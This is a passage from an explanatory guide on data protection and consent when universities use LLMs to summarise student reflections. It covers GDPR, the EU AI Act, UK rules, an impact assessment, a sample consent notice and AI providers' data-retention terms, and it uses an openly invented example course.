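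The Meta ruling also holds that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. On a strict reading, if one of a week's 400 reflections mentions medication, the team needs an exception before it can export them as a batch.

None of the exceptions fits a weekly teaching summary well. The exception for substantial public interest applies only where national law provides for it, and the one for research also needs a basis in law. Explicit consent is possible if students can refuse without any disadvantage, but Hanna can't consent for her brother.

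The team should therefore try to keep sensitive details out of the export. It can ask students about the reading instead of what held them back, let them withhold a reflection from the model, and leave out the hospital placement reflections. Some sensitive details will still get through, and the university's data protection officer should know this before approving the project.

### Research and other new purposes

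Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an organisation may not reuse data in a way that is incompatible with the original purpose. The law presumes that reuse for scientific research is compatible if the researchers have safeguards, such as using coded data or collecting less of it.

An outside researcher who studies loneliness could therefore find it easier to obtain students' reflections under the GDPR than under FERPA's studies exception, which requires a link to improving instruction. The researcher would still need an Article 9 exception to use health details, and the available exceptions vary between countries. The university would also normally have to tell students about the new use. A company that wants to use the reflections to improve its product can't obtain the same treatment just by calling the work research.

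### The university's contract with the provider

The university decides why and how to use the reflections, which makes it the controller. A provider that handles them only on the university's instructions is a processor. The two need a contract that limits the provider to those instructions and requires it to keep the text secure, help the university respond to students' requests about their data, and delete or return the text when the service ends.

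A provider that trains its own model on the reflections becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own lawful basis, and the university needs one for sharing the data with it. This can easily happen by accident when a lecturer enters reflections into a personal chatbot account, because the company may train its models on those chats.

A tool may also involve more than one company. If a tutoring tool passes each question to another company's model, the tutoring company needs the university's authorisation, and the model company must accept equivalent duties. The team should ask for the full list of companies before signing.

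#### Sending the text abroad

Text may leave the EU only with certain protections. The simplest is a European Commission decision that the destination's law protects data adequately. For the United States, the decision covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Since the Court of Justice struck down both previous arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, the contract should include a fallback in case this one is struck down too.

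The usual fallback is a set of standard contract terms approved by the Commission, plus an assessment of whether the destination country's surveillance laws would undermine them. Even if the text is stored on a server in Frankfurt, it can count as a transfer if a company's support staff in another country can read it.

### Requests for access and erasure

Hanna can ask for her personal data at any time, and the university normally has one month to provide it. She is entitled to the original text of her reflection, the prompts that contained it, and any summaries or scores about her. Since the university can link the code S-217 to her, it must include records that identify her only by that code. It may first have to remove details about other people.

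Erasure is less straightforward. Hanna can object to a use that relies on public task, and the university must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It may be entitled to keep the original as a record of assessed work, but keeping the spreadsheet, the stored prompt and the provider's copy would be much harder to defend. If the university erases data, it must also tell the provider unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so the team needs to know where all six copies are.

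### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include four kinds used in education: systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. High-risk systems must have risk management, technical documentation, activity records and human oversight.

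The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include examples similar to the course. The main distinction is between evaluation that counts towards a grade and feedback that only helps students learn.

| Use | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Analytics that show teachers students' progress and engagement | Not high-risk |
| A tutor that gives feedback as students learn | Not high-risk |
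| Proposing marks that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
| End-of-unit reports that teachers use when deciding grades | High-risk |
| Recommending a beginner or advanced class | High-risk |
| Watching for cheating during an online exam | High-risk |
| Checking submitted essays for plagiarism | Not high-risk |
| Averaging marks that have already been given | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |

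The weekly summary is therefore not high-risk, but the same software could become high-risk if the lecturer used its output in grading. Having a person approve each mark would not change the classification. Splitting the work between two models would not change it either, because under the draft, linked components count as one system if their combined output influences the decision.

The Act generally classifies a system by the purpose its maker intended, but an organisation that repurposes a general chatbot for a high-risk use takes on the maker's legal duties. A university could take on these duties if a lecturer pastes essays into a chatbot and asks it for final marks.

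The European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems are not binding, and the Commission may have changed the examples since publishing the draft. It invited comments until 23 July 2026, according to its web page about the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

#### Emotion recognition and sentiment analysis

The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. The wording of the ban doesn't mention any particular type of data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, and the Commission's guidelines apply that limit to the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's summary, lists systems that infer emotions from written text among those outside the ban, so a model that labels written reflections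 "anxious" or "discouraged" would probably fall outside it too.

Sentiment analysis of typed reflections is therefore probably lawful under the AI Act, although only the courts can give a binding answer. The ban does apply if students speak to the tutor and software judges their mood from their tone. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that biometric data also include keystroke patterns. The ban would therefore cover a tool that guessed frustration from typing rhythm, but probably not the course's click log, which records which pages students open rather than how they type.

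An emotion label that is lawful under other rules can still breach the GDPR. The label "seems depressed" is health data whether it comes from a voice or an essay, so processing it needs an Article 9 exception.

#### The dates that apply now

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties. Unlike the proposed GDPR amendments, this part of the digital omnibus is now law.

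| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk education systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, which probably include public universities, must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. The delay did not affect the transparency duties, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, so the course's AI tutor must already make clear that it is not a person.

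### What differs in the United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended its version of the GDPR, and most of the data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026. The definition of personal data and the need for a lawful basis remain. *EDPS v SRB* doesn't bind UK courts, although they may take it into account. These are the differences most likely to affect a learning analytics project:

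| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions made only by software | Unlawful without explicit consent, a contract that needs them or a specific law | Lawful with safeguards such as human review, but with tight limits if they use health or other sensitive data |
| Research | Favourable treatment, with details left partly to national law | Explicitly includes commercial research that can reasonably be described as scientific |
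| Access requests | One month, with extensions for complex requests | Same limit, but the search only has to be reasonable and proportionate |
| Complaints | Usually go to the regulator | The organisation must also have its own procedure and acknowledge complaints within 30 days |
| High-risk AI in education | AI Act | No equivalent law |

An EU university would normally break the law if it let a model alone decide which students had to repeat a module. A UK university might not, provided students could contest the result and ask for a person to review it. But students' reflections often mention health, so a decision based on them could fall under the UK's tighter limits on automated decisions that use health data.

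Personal data can move freely from the EU to the UK because the Commission renewed its adequacy decision in December 2025. The decision runs until December 2031.

#### Services for children

The ICO's children's code sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. They include collecting as little data as possible, setting privacy options to high by default and switching profiling off by default unless there is a compelling reason for it. The code doesn't apply to schools themselves, or to an education company that handles pupils' data only on a school's instructions and for the school's own educational purposes. It is likely to apply to a company that uses pupils' chats to develop its products.

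England's Department for Education has separate standards for generative AI products in schools and colleges. It published them in January 2025 as "expectations" and expanded them a year later. They are not law, but a school can use them as a checklist when it buys a product. Under the privacy standards, a supplier should explain clearly how it uses personal data and should not use that data for commercial purposes, including training models, without a proper lawful basis. The standards also cover copyright. Pupils normally own the copyright in their work, so a supplier needs permission from the pupil, or from a parent if the pupil is too young to give it, before training a model on an essay.

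The 2026 version added standards on pupils' mental health, emotional development and thinking skills. Products should detect signs of distress, direct the pupil to help and alert the school's safeguarding staff where necessary. Detecting distress requires software to examine what pupils write, which conflicts with collecting as little data as possible. For a course with 11-year-olds, a sensible compromise is to alert one trained member of staff to a worrying message and keep the rest of the chat off the dashboard.

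### An impact assessment for the course

Both the GDPR and UK law require a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. European regulators use nine signs of high risk and generally expect an assessment if a project has two. The course has at least three: sensitive data, new technology, and people with less power than the organisation. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to address them.

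The example below is for the EU version of the course. The team wanted to summarise everything, but writing the assessment has led it to drop several sources.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What will the team do? | Use an LLM to write a weekly summary, for the lecturer only, of what students found difficult |
| Which data will it use? | Up to 4,800 reflections, with names and student numbers removed |
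| What has it left out? | The click log, forum posts, tutor chats and hospital placement reflections, because the lecturer's question doesn't need them |
| Why not read a sample instead? | Reading 25 reflections a week would take 50 minutes, but a difficulty affecting 20 of the 400 students would be missing from the sample about one week in four |
| What is the lawful basis? | Public task |
| What about sensitive details? | The prompt asks only about the reading. Students choose whether a reflection goes to the model and give explicit consent for any sensitive details about themselves. Health details about relatives may still get through |
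| Who receives the text? | One provider, named in the privacy notice, which acts as a processor, doesn't train on the text and deletes it within 30 days |
| Where does it go? | A server in the EU, with no access from outside |
| Is it high-risk under the AI Act? | No, provided nobody uses the summaries in grading |
| How can students use their rights? | One person can find and delete every copy filed under a student's code |

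The answer about sampling needs the most scrutiny, because a regulator could reasonably conclude that 50 minutes of reading a week is enough, since a difficulty missed one week might appear the next. If the lecturer agrees that this is enough, the university doesn't need to send any reflections to a provider.

If the project goes ahead, the team rates each risk before and after the measures meant to reduce it. The ratings are judgements, but the team should base them on test results where it can. The first row uses the invented result from the tutors' recognition test.

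| Risk | Before | Measures | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor recognises a student and learns something private | High | Tutors don't see the summaries, which contain no quotations and no counts below ten | Low |
| A name or revealing detail reaches the provider | High | Software removes names first, and the contract limits use and storage | Not yet known |
| The model wrongly reports that a student is ill | Medium | The model writes about the whole course and produces no flags for individuals | Low |
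| A student reports danger and nobody notices | Medium | The form says where to get urgent help, and a named member of staff checks for such messages every working day | Medium |
| Staff start using the summaries to grade students | Medium | The summaries omit codes, and any new use needs a new assessment | Low |

The data protection officer has to advise on the assessment, and the team should ask some students for their views where appropriate. Students may notice risks that staff have missed, such as a form that makes it obvious who has opted out. If a high risk remained after all the measures, the university would have to consult its regulator before starting. The team can't yet rule out a high risk because it hasn't measured how many names its software misses, and it should not send any reflections until it has.

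## Asking learners for consent

Under the impact assessment, students can choose each week whether their reflection goes to the model. Their consent is valid only if they know what they are agreeing to, are free to refuse, agree to a specific use and can withdraw later. Learner text makes all four conditions hard to meet, and a better consent form solves only some of the problems.

### Can a student refuse a teacher who grades them?

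When a lecturer who marks a student's reflections asks to send them to an AI model, the student may agree just to avoid seeming difficult. Promising that refusal won't affect marks helps, but the promise is more convincing if the person marking the work can't see whether the student agreed.

Researchers have tried several ways to separate requests for consent from grading. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) describes a compulsory homework exercise for high school students, who could refuse the use of their data without penalty. *Dataset of GenAI-Assisted Information Problem Solving in Education* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a course assignment at Monash University in Australia, set on a platform with a built-in chatbot. Students could opt out by writing to the research team, and could do the assignment with other tools. Sixty-five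 chose not to use the platform, so at least some students felt able to refuse.

In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 36 undergraduates through campus flyers instead of a course. They paid each student up to $20 for their complete ChatGPT history, and de-identified the histories before any researcher read them. Recruiting outside a course avoids pressure from a teacher, but people who volunteer a year of private chats may care less about privacy than most students do.

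In the 400-student course, someone outside the teaching team should keep the list of students' consent choices. Refusing should not disadvantage students in any other way either. A student who leaves a reflection out of the summary loses almost nothing, but one who refuses the AI tutor's terms loses a study aid, so agreement to those terms is less voluntary.

### Can anyone describe the future uses of a model?

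A request such as "We may use your data for research and service improvement" covers uses that nobody has thought of yet, so students can't judge it the way they can judge a specific request, such as "An AI model will list what people found difficult in this week's reading."

*Interaction Effects Between Learner Characteristics and Dialogue Format* (2026) describes a school that had guardians' written consent to share pupils' information, including their interests and activity records, with any outside organisation the principal approved. The researchers chose to collect no names and to include only pupils who agreed to the particular study. But the guardians' consent would also have covered an organisation that collected names and didn't ask pupils to agree.

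Even when the use is specific, nobody can list everything a future model could infer from the text. A student who let a university keep a de-identified essay in 2022 could hardly have foreseen how easily an LLM can now search for its author. The team can limit this risk by deleting the text on a fixed date and asking for consent again before any new use.

Jones (2019), in *Learning Analytics and Higher Education*, argues for privacy dashboards where students could control their consent and institutions could justify their practices. A dashboard would make it easier for students to change their minds, but it couldn't describe unknown uses of their data, and students who get too many requests may stop reading them.

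### Who consents for a classmate or parent?

A student who writes about Tom in group 4 or a father who has lost his job can't consent for them. The team could ask them directly, but the request could do more harm than the analysis. Tom would learn that a classmate had written about his drinking, and the father would learn what his child had told the university.

Students don't always protect other people's details. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, one student admitted to being more careful with their own contact details than with someone else's, and called this "not good".

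The team can't get consent from the people learners mention, so it has to remove those people's details or leave out the text. The Monash researchers read the chatbot dialogues by hand and removed references to specific individuals before releasing the data. Those students were writing data science proposals, which probably mention far fewer relatives and flatmates than weekly reflections do.

### What can withdrawal achieve?

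The later Hanna withdraws, the less the university can do.

| When Hanna withdraws | What the university can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the export | Leave out her reflection | Nothing has happened yet |
| After the provider receives it | Delete its own copies and tell the provider to delete the text | Anything the provider's staff have already read |
| After the lecturer reads the summary | Produce a new summary without her reflection | What the lecturer remembers |
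| After researchers publish the data | Remove her records from the public version | Copies that other people have downloaded |
| After a model trains on it | Retrain the model without her text, or stop using it | Anything the model has already revealed |

Training is the hardest to reverse. When a model is trained on a reflection, the text slightly changes many of the numbers that make up the model, and thousands of other texts change the same numbers, so there may be no separate copy of Hanna's text to delete. The most reliable remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on her text and retrain it without that text. A university could do this with a small model it had trained on 4,800 reflections, but the developer of a large commercial model is very unlikely to do it for one student. Researchers have also explored "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a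 text's influence without full retraining, but a student couldn't easily check whether they had worked. The team should therefore keep all reflections out of training.

To honor a withdrawal, a team must also be able to find the student's records. At Monash, Li and colleagues replaced email addresses with random codes but kept a separate, secure file linking the two, solely so that students could withdraw. Destroying such a file makes re-identification harder, but the team may then be unable to find the records of a student who wants to withdraw.

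### What students decide when they know the risk

Few students can give informed consent if they don't know that others could identify them. Ito and colleagues, the Kyoto University team that measured unicity in educational logs, surveyed 19 undergraduates who used the BookRoll e-book system in their own studies. They asked each student three times about sharing learning data with outside researchers:

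1. The first question was about raw data, with nothing removed. Most students agreed to share it, but five of them said they would change how they used the system. Their answers included keeping the reading open to look studious, and taking fewer notes to avoid showing what they didn't know.
2. The researchers then explained pseudonymisation and asked again. No one who agreed this time expected to behave differently.
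3. Finally, the researchers explained the measured re-identification risk, using an example in which someone matches social media posts to the log. None of the 19 had known about this risk. Five reconsidered sharing their data, and four who were still willing said they would change how they used social media, for example by no longer posting about their use of the system.

The second answers show that students were comfortable with pseudonymised data partly because they didn't know someone could trace it back to them.

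Giving outsiders access to student data may change what they learn from it. Ito and colleagues call any such change the "third-party access effect." Some students may leave the dataset, while others may stay but behave differently.

#### How a few opt-outs could change a result

The same study examined whether opt-outs could change research findings. The researchers had three LLMs write programs to choose measures of student activity from the timestamps in the four sets of logs used in their unicity test. The LLMs saw only a description of the data. Linear regressions then used these measures to predict how strongly each student's study time was concentrated in particular parts of the day.

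A regression might show that students with longer sessions have stronger study habits. The researchers estimated the smallest group of students whose removal would reverse a finding like this or change whether it was statistically significant. In all four datasets, removing fewer than 10% of students was enough to change many of the findings.

This is a worst case, because the method searches for the students whose absence would change the result most. The students who actually opt out are unlikely to match that group exactly, although they aren't random either. The estimates were rougher for the two smaller datasets, and the method sometimes found no group that would change a result. Ito and colleagues add that a fragile finding can still be true of the students in the data, but may not apply to others.

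The survey is too small to predict how many students would opt out. Five out of 19 is 26%, but even if the 19 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 51%. The students also answered hypothetical questions, and hearing about the risk just before the last question may have suggested that they should change their minds. The researchers present the third-party access effect as a possibility that still needs testing.

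Not telling students about the risk wouldn't solve the problem. They could still hear about it from news of a data breach and start writing less, and the team wouldn't know why.

### What students accept

Whether students consent depends heavily on which data a system collects. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 330 secondary school pupils in China which information an AI maths tutor could use to decide when to help.

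| Information | Pupils willing to let the tutor use it |
|---|---|
| Problem-solving steps | 74.5% |
| Frequent types of mistake | 73.0% |
| How long they have been stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |
| None of these | 8.5% |

In the same survey, 61% called this kind of tutoring mostly or completely acceptable. A consent form with only that general question would have hidden that most pupils did not choose attention tracking.

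*A decade later*, presented in April 2026, found a similar pattern among 369 people who watched videos of three learning analytics systems. They were generally unwilling to share personal data, especially for emotion detection and gaze tracking. Students in the course might likewise accept a summary of what confused them but object to a model inferring their mood from late-night clicks.

Students also care who receives the data. *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?* (2026) found them willing to share data that supported their learning and careers, but cautious about outside organisations. In *Towards More Transparency in Learning Analytics* (Sepp, 2025), 187 Australian students rated whether different parties should have access to their educational data, from 1 (definitely shouldn't) to 4 (definitely should). Instructors averaged between 3.3 and 3.5 across groups, while private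 companies averaged at most 1.3. Students might therefore like the idea of a weekly summary but object to a company producing it.

### Whether notices change what students type

Before rating access, each student in Sepp's experiment saw one of three privacy notices from an invented university: a vague statement, a detailed text, or a label with icons like those in app stores. The detailed text and the label both made students more confident about which data the university collected, but not more accepting of the collection. Neither was clearly better. The team should therefore write a detailed notice to inform students, but shouldn't expect it to increase acceptance. Because the experiment measured understanding straight after students saw the notice, it can't show how many would read one in a course handbook.

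A notice that appears while someone is typing may have more effect. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, ten computer science students worked with emails, contracts and other documents in a copy of ChatGPT. In a second session, whenever they tried to send names, addresses or certain other identifiers, a panel appeared that let them remove or replace those details.

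Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of considering privacy, and none used the privacy settings. With it, eight anonymised at least some of the flagged details, and five used a setting that turned off memory or model training. But only one looked for sensitive details the panel had missed. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or suspected there were more, but did nothing. Students may take a partial warning as a sign that everything else is safe to send.

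In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) also surveyed the same ten students. Before the sessions, three mentioned masking individual details as a way to protect themselves; at least a week afterwards, all ten did. This shows they remembered the technique, but not that they used it in their own chats. All ten also saw the panel in their second session, so practice may explain some of the change in behaviour.

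### Four ways to decide

#### Individual opt-in

Opt-in consent uses only the data of students who agree. Its main advantage is that nobody mistakes silence for agreement. *Autonomous LLM-generated Feedback for Student Exercises in Introductory Software Engineering Courses* (2026) used explicit consent for AI feedback on voluntary exercises and removed names and student numbers before sending the answers to the model.

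The drawback of asking for consent is that many students never answer. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, emailed 4,000 University of Michigan students a hypothetical request to use their data, worded as opt-in for half of them and opt-out for the other half. Only 272 answered, and 72% of those agreed. If the choices had been real, opt-in would have included 5% of its group (101 of 2,000 students) and opt-out 98% (all but 47 of 2,000).

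Low response can also skew the data. Across both versions, 17 of the 684 Black students (2.5%) said yes, compared with 71 of the 1,108 white students (6.4%), mainly because Black students were less likely to answer. The headline of the University of Michigan School of Information's *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data* (2021) is misleading, because women answered more often than men, and among students who answered, neither women nor Black students were significantly more likely to refuse. A question on the weekly submission form would probably get far more answers than an email, but the team should still check who is missing from the data.

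#### Opt-out

Opt-out consent keeps nearly everyone in the data while letting those who object leave. The Monash study used it, notifying learners on the course page, in class and by email, and treated continued use of the platform as consent.

A student who doesn't opt out may not have read the notice. The wording can also confuse people. One Michigan student chose "yes" thinking it meant joining, when it meant opting out. Among those who answered, 78% agreed under the opt-in wording and 67% under the opt-out wording. Li and colleagues reported no significant difference (p = 0.39), but a standard test on their published counts gives p ≈ 0.04, so the wording may have mattered. Opt-out is easier to defend for routine activity counts than for reflections about illness or family trouble.

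#### Strong institutional duties without consent

Some researchers think individual choice is the wrong protection. In Inside Higher Ed, one of the Michigan researchers argued that rushing to offer opt-outs may hurt students, because the resulting data would represent some groups poorly. The researcher also argued that the university can assess a provider's contract better than an 18-year-old can, that students' consent doesn't make an unsafe use safe, and that everyone should benefit from a use that is safe and useful.

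Some researchers already study student data without individual consent. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI model examined students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel as part of their course. The ethics board later approved research on the exam records and waived consent because the researchers had anonymised the data before analysis. *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (2026) reused routine student records without formal ethics approval, which local rules did not require for de-identified teaching records.

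Both decisions relied on de-identification, but removing names from reflections often leaves the writer recognisable. *Transparency and Consent* (2023) found that students accepted analytics only if it was transparent and they had a way to consent, and warned that universities could otherwise lose students' trust.

#### Governance with student representatives

Individual students can usually only accept or refuse the university's terms, but a committee that includes students can change them. It can read the contract, see the re-identification test results and demand that the team drop the click log. Its decisions also protect people the university could never ask for consent, such as Hanna's brother.

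In *Beyond Compliance*, Varadaraju and Vijayakumar (2026) propose a review in which a university approves, revises, pilots or pauses each analytics project, then reassesses it after launch. In their example, a university flags students whose risk score reaches 60. Lowering the threshold to 40 could flag many more, so they argue that staff shouldn't make such a change informally. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions. Two students on a committee can't represent all 400 students or consent to the use of someone else's health details.

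### A notice for the course

A committee with student members should approve the limits on the weekly summary, and the team should then let each student opt in, because reflections can include sensitive details. Outside research should require a separate opt-in. The team shouldn't offer model training as an option, since it couldn't honour a student's withdrawal of consent.

The notice below belongs on the submission form, next to an unticked box. It uses the invented test result in which tutors recognised the writers of 9 out of 60 reflections. Italics mark what the university can't promise.

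> **May an AI model read this reflection?**
>
> We want to give your lecturer a weekly list of what students found difficult in the reading. The list will contain no quotations and no counts below ten.
>
> If you tick the box, our software will remove the names and student numbers it finds. We will then send your reflection to the private company named at the end of this form. Our contract bars the company from training models on it and requires deletion within 30 days. *We can't promise that our software will find every name, or that the company will never make a mistake.*
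>
> *We can't promise that nobody will recognise you.* In a test, tutors recognised the writers of 9 out of 60 reflections without names.
>
> Ticking the box includes anything you have written about your own health, religion or other sensitive matters. Please leave out details about other people. *We can't get their permission, and we may not catch every detail.*
>
> You can say no. Your lecturer won't see your choice, and it won't affect your marks.
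>
> You can change your mind later. We will delete our copies made for this project and tell the company to delete its copy. *We can't make your lecturer forget a list they have already read.*
>
> We will ask you again before any new use. *We can't predict what future software could learn from a copy that someone failed to delete.*
>
> If you need urgent help, use the contacts below. A member of staff checks reflections every working day, but *we can't promise to see your message in time.*

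A separate box for health details would create a list of students who had written about their health, even though it might seem more precise. Before using the notice, the team should ask a few students to read it and explain in their own words who will receive their reflection and what happens if they say no. If they get either answer wrong, the team should rewrite the notice.

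## Choosing where the text is processed and who may read it

In the notice, the team promises students that one named company will receive their reflections, won't train models on them and will delete them within 30 days. Whether the team can keep those promises depends on where the model runs. The team could use a lecturer's personal chatbot account, a contract between the university and an AI company, a cloud account that the university controls, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The table shows what usually applies to each option in autumn 2026.

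| | Personal chatbot account | Contract with an AI company | University's cloud account | Model on the university's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the text stays | Until the user deletes it, plus up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for most automated requests; often longer in a chat workspace | Often up to 30 days | As long as the university chooses |
| Outsiders who may read it | Company staff and contractors | Company staff, mainly to investigate abuse | Cloud company's staff, mainly to investigate abuse | None |
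| Use for training | Depends on the user's settings | Not unless the university agrees | Not unless the university agrees | Only by the university |
| Subcontractors | The company's choice | The company's choice, within the contract | The cloud company's, and sometimes the model developer's | None, unless the university outsources its computing |
| Cost | Free, or a small subscription | Tens of dollars for automated requests; a workspace charges per user | Tens of dollars, plus setup | A suitable computer and staff time |
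| Quality | High on paid plans | High | High | Usually somewhat lower |

The price of the model hardly matters. A reflection that takes two minutes to read has about 400 words, so the course's 4,800 reflections come to roughly 2.6 million tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, processing them all would cost about $26. The staff time needed to negotiate a contract or maintain a server would cost far more.

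### Personal chatbot accounts

A personal account is the easiest option but the worst for privacy. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on conversations in individual accounts unless the user opts out. Opting out covers only new conversations, so a lecturer who changes the setting in week 7 does not withdraw student reflections entered in weeks 1 to 6.

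OpenAI says its authorised staff and contractors can read consumer chats to investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has similar terms. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training. Turning the setting off later doesn't remove the text from models that have already learned from it. If a lecturer gives a summary a thumbs up, Anthropic also keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years.

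OpenAI's temporary chats come closer to the notice's promises, because the company doesn't train on them and keeps a copy for no more than 30 days. But the university still has no agreement with it.

Products for individual teachers don't fully solve this. OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT for Teachers by default, but its list of products that let customers control retention includes ChatGPT Edu, the university version, and omits ChatGPT for Teachers. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reported that Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers with a pledge to align with FERPA. In August, Anthropic clarified that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might still violate FERPA.

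### A contract with an AI company

If a university buys a chat workspace for its staff and students, the AI company doesn't train on the chats by default, but the university could read them. OpenAI lets Edu customers connect workspace logs to the tools they use for legal searches and security monitoring, so an administrator investigating an unrelated matter could come across Hanna's reflection.

Workspaces may also keep text for too long. OpenAI states on its training site that ChatGPT Enterprise keeps chats until the user deletes them, and that the shortest automatic deletion period is 90 days. If Edu has the same minimum, the team could keep its 30-day promise only by deleting chats by hand. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a six-year default, which organisations can shorten, for transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' own machines.

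An application programming interface (API) suits the weekly summary better. It lets a program send text to the model without a chat window. By default, OpenAI keeps API requests and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic doesn't normally keep them. The university can also apply to either company for zero data retention, which means the company doesn't store the text once the model has answered.

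These terms may not apply, depending on how the team sends the text. Neither company's zero-retention arrangement covers batches, which are the obvious way to process 400 reflections. OpenAI stores batch data until someone deletes it, and Anthropic stores it for 29 days. Separately uploaded files also remain until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date the team has set. Sending the reflections one at a time in ordinary requests avoids both problems, and any extra time doesn't matter because nobody is waiting for the summary.

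#### The strongest models have stricter terms

AI companies increasingly want to keep text from their most capable models, because some kinds of misuse can be detected only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for the Claude Fable and Mythos models, whichever cloud they run on. This requirement is incompatible with a notice that promises deletion within 30 days. Listing what students found hard in the reading doesn't require the most capable model, so the team can choose another.

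There are ways round the requirement. Anthropic is temporarily offering some customers zero retention for its Fable models, and plans to let organisations hold the monitoring data in their own cloud. OpenAI is testing automated checks that compare related requests without showing the text to its staff. It says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that staff would receive only a signal about the type of activity. However, its API terms let it withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after giving notice. In one version, used to investigate severe risks, its staff could read text that the software had flagged.

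Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. This is a particular problem for reflections, because software that looks for violence could flag a student's account of an assault as a threat, and the company could then keep the most sensitive reflections longest.

#### Where the company stores and processes the text

A provider may store text in one region and process it in another. OpenAI can do both in the EU for customers with approved retention controls. In the UK it offers only storage, so it may still process a British university's text abroad. The regional service adds 10% to the price of newer models, or less than $3 for the example course.

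Subcontractors may also handle readable text. For its US and EU addresses, OpenAI uses a service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that decrypts incoming requests within the region. The team's promise that the reflections go to "one company" is therefore too simple. The notice should say that the company uses subcontractors and link to its list of them.

### A cloud account that the university controls

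Many universities already rent computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and can run commercial models there. The main attraction is that the model's developer may never receive the text. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, wrote on the company's help forum (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*) that Microsoft's version of the OpenAI service kept prompts for up to 30 days, that OpenAI could not access them, and that approved customers could avoid storage. That answer dates from February 2025, so the team should check the current terms.

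Product names can mislead a university about which company processes its data. Amazon is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, even though both are in Amazon's cloud. Google's cloud also has two versions, one with Google as the processor and one with Anthropic. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the processor. A privacy notice that names the wrong company would mislead students even if their text was safe.

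This control also makes the university responsible for deciding who can log in, how long to keep its own logs and whether a storage folder is open to the internet, and it can get any of these decisions wrong.

### A model on the university's own computer

With a local model, no outside company receives the reflections, so there are no provider terms to check. Other organisations that handle confidential records, including some in medicine and journalism, have turned to open models for similar reasons.

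Chacko and colleagues ran CS-Guide on their own server, and it was accurate enough for a harder task than listing what confused people. This weakens the usual objection to local processing, which is that the quality is too low. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle either, since a machine processing 500 tokens a second would finish one week's 400 reflections, about 210,000 tokens, in seven minutes.

A local model still leaves copies of the text in server logs and backups, and somebody has to install security updates. Some software for running local models can also pass requests to a hosted model, so the team should disconnect the machine from the internet and check that the summary still works.

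The choice of recipient may also reassure students less than the team expects. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 US ChatGPT users to judge scenarios in which an organisation received their chats. Their judgements did not detectably differ between hospitals, university researchers and big technology companies. Asking for consent, anonymising the chats and removing personal information did affect their judgements. The Australian students in Sepp's study, by contrast, trusted instructors with their educational data far more than they trusted companies. Perhaps people judge recipients of schoolwork differently from recipients of their whole chat history.

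A local model is probably the best choice for the example course if the university's IT staff will maintain it. The lecturer can test how well it summarizes by inventing 25 reflections and comparing its summary of them with a commercial model's. If the local model misses difficulties that the commercial model finds, an API contract with zero retention is the next best option.

### Federated learning

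Federated learning lets several institutions train one model without pooling their data. Suppose five universities want a model that sorts reflections by topic. A central server sends each of them the same starting model. Each university trains its copy on its own students' text and sends back the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model and starts again.

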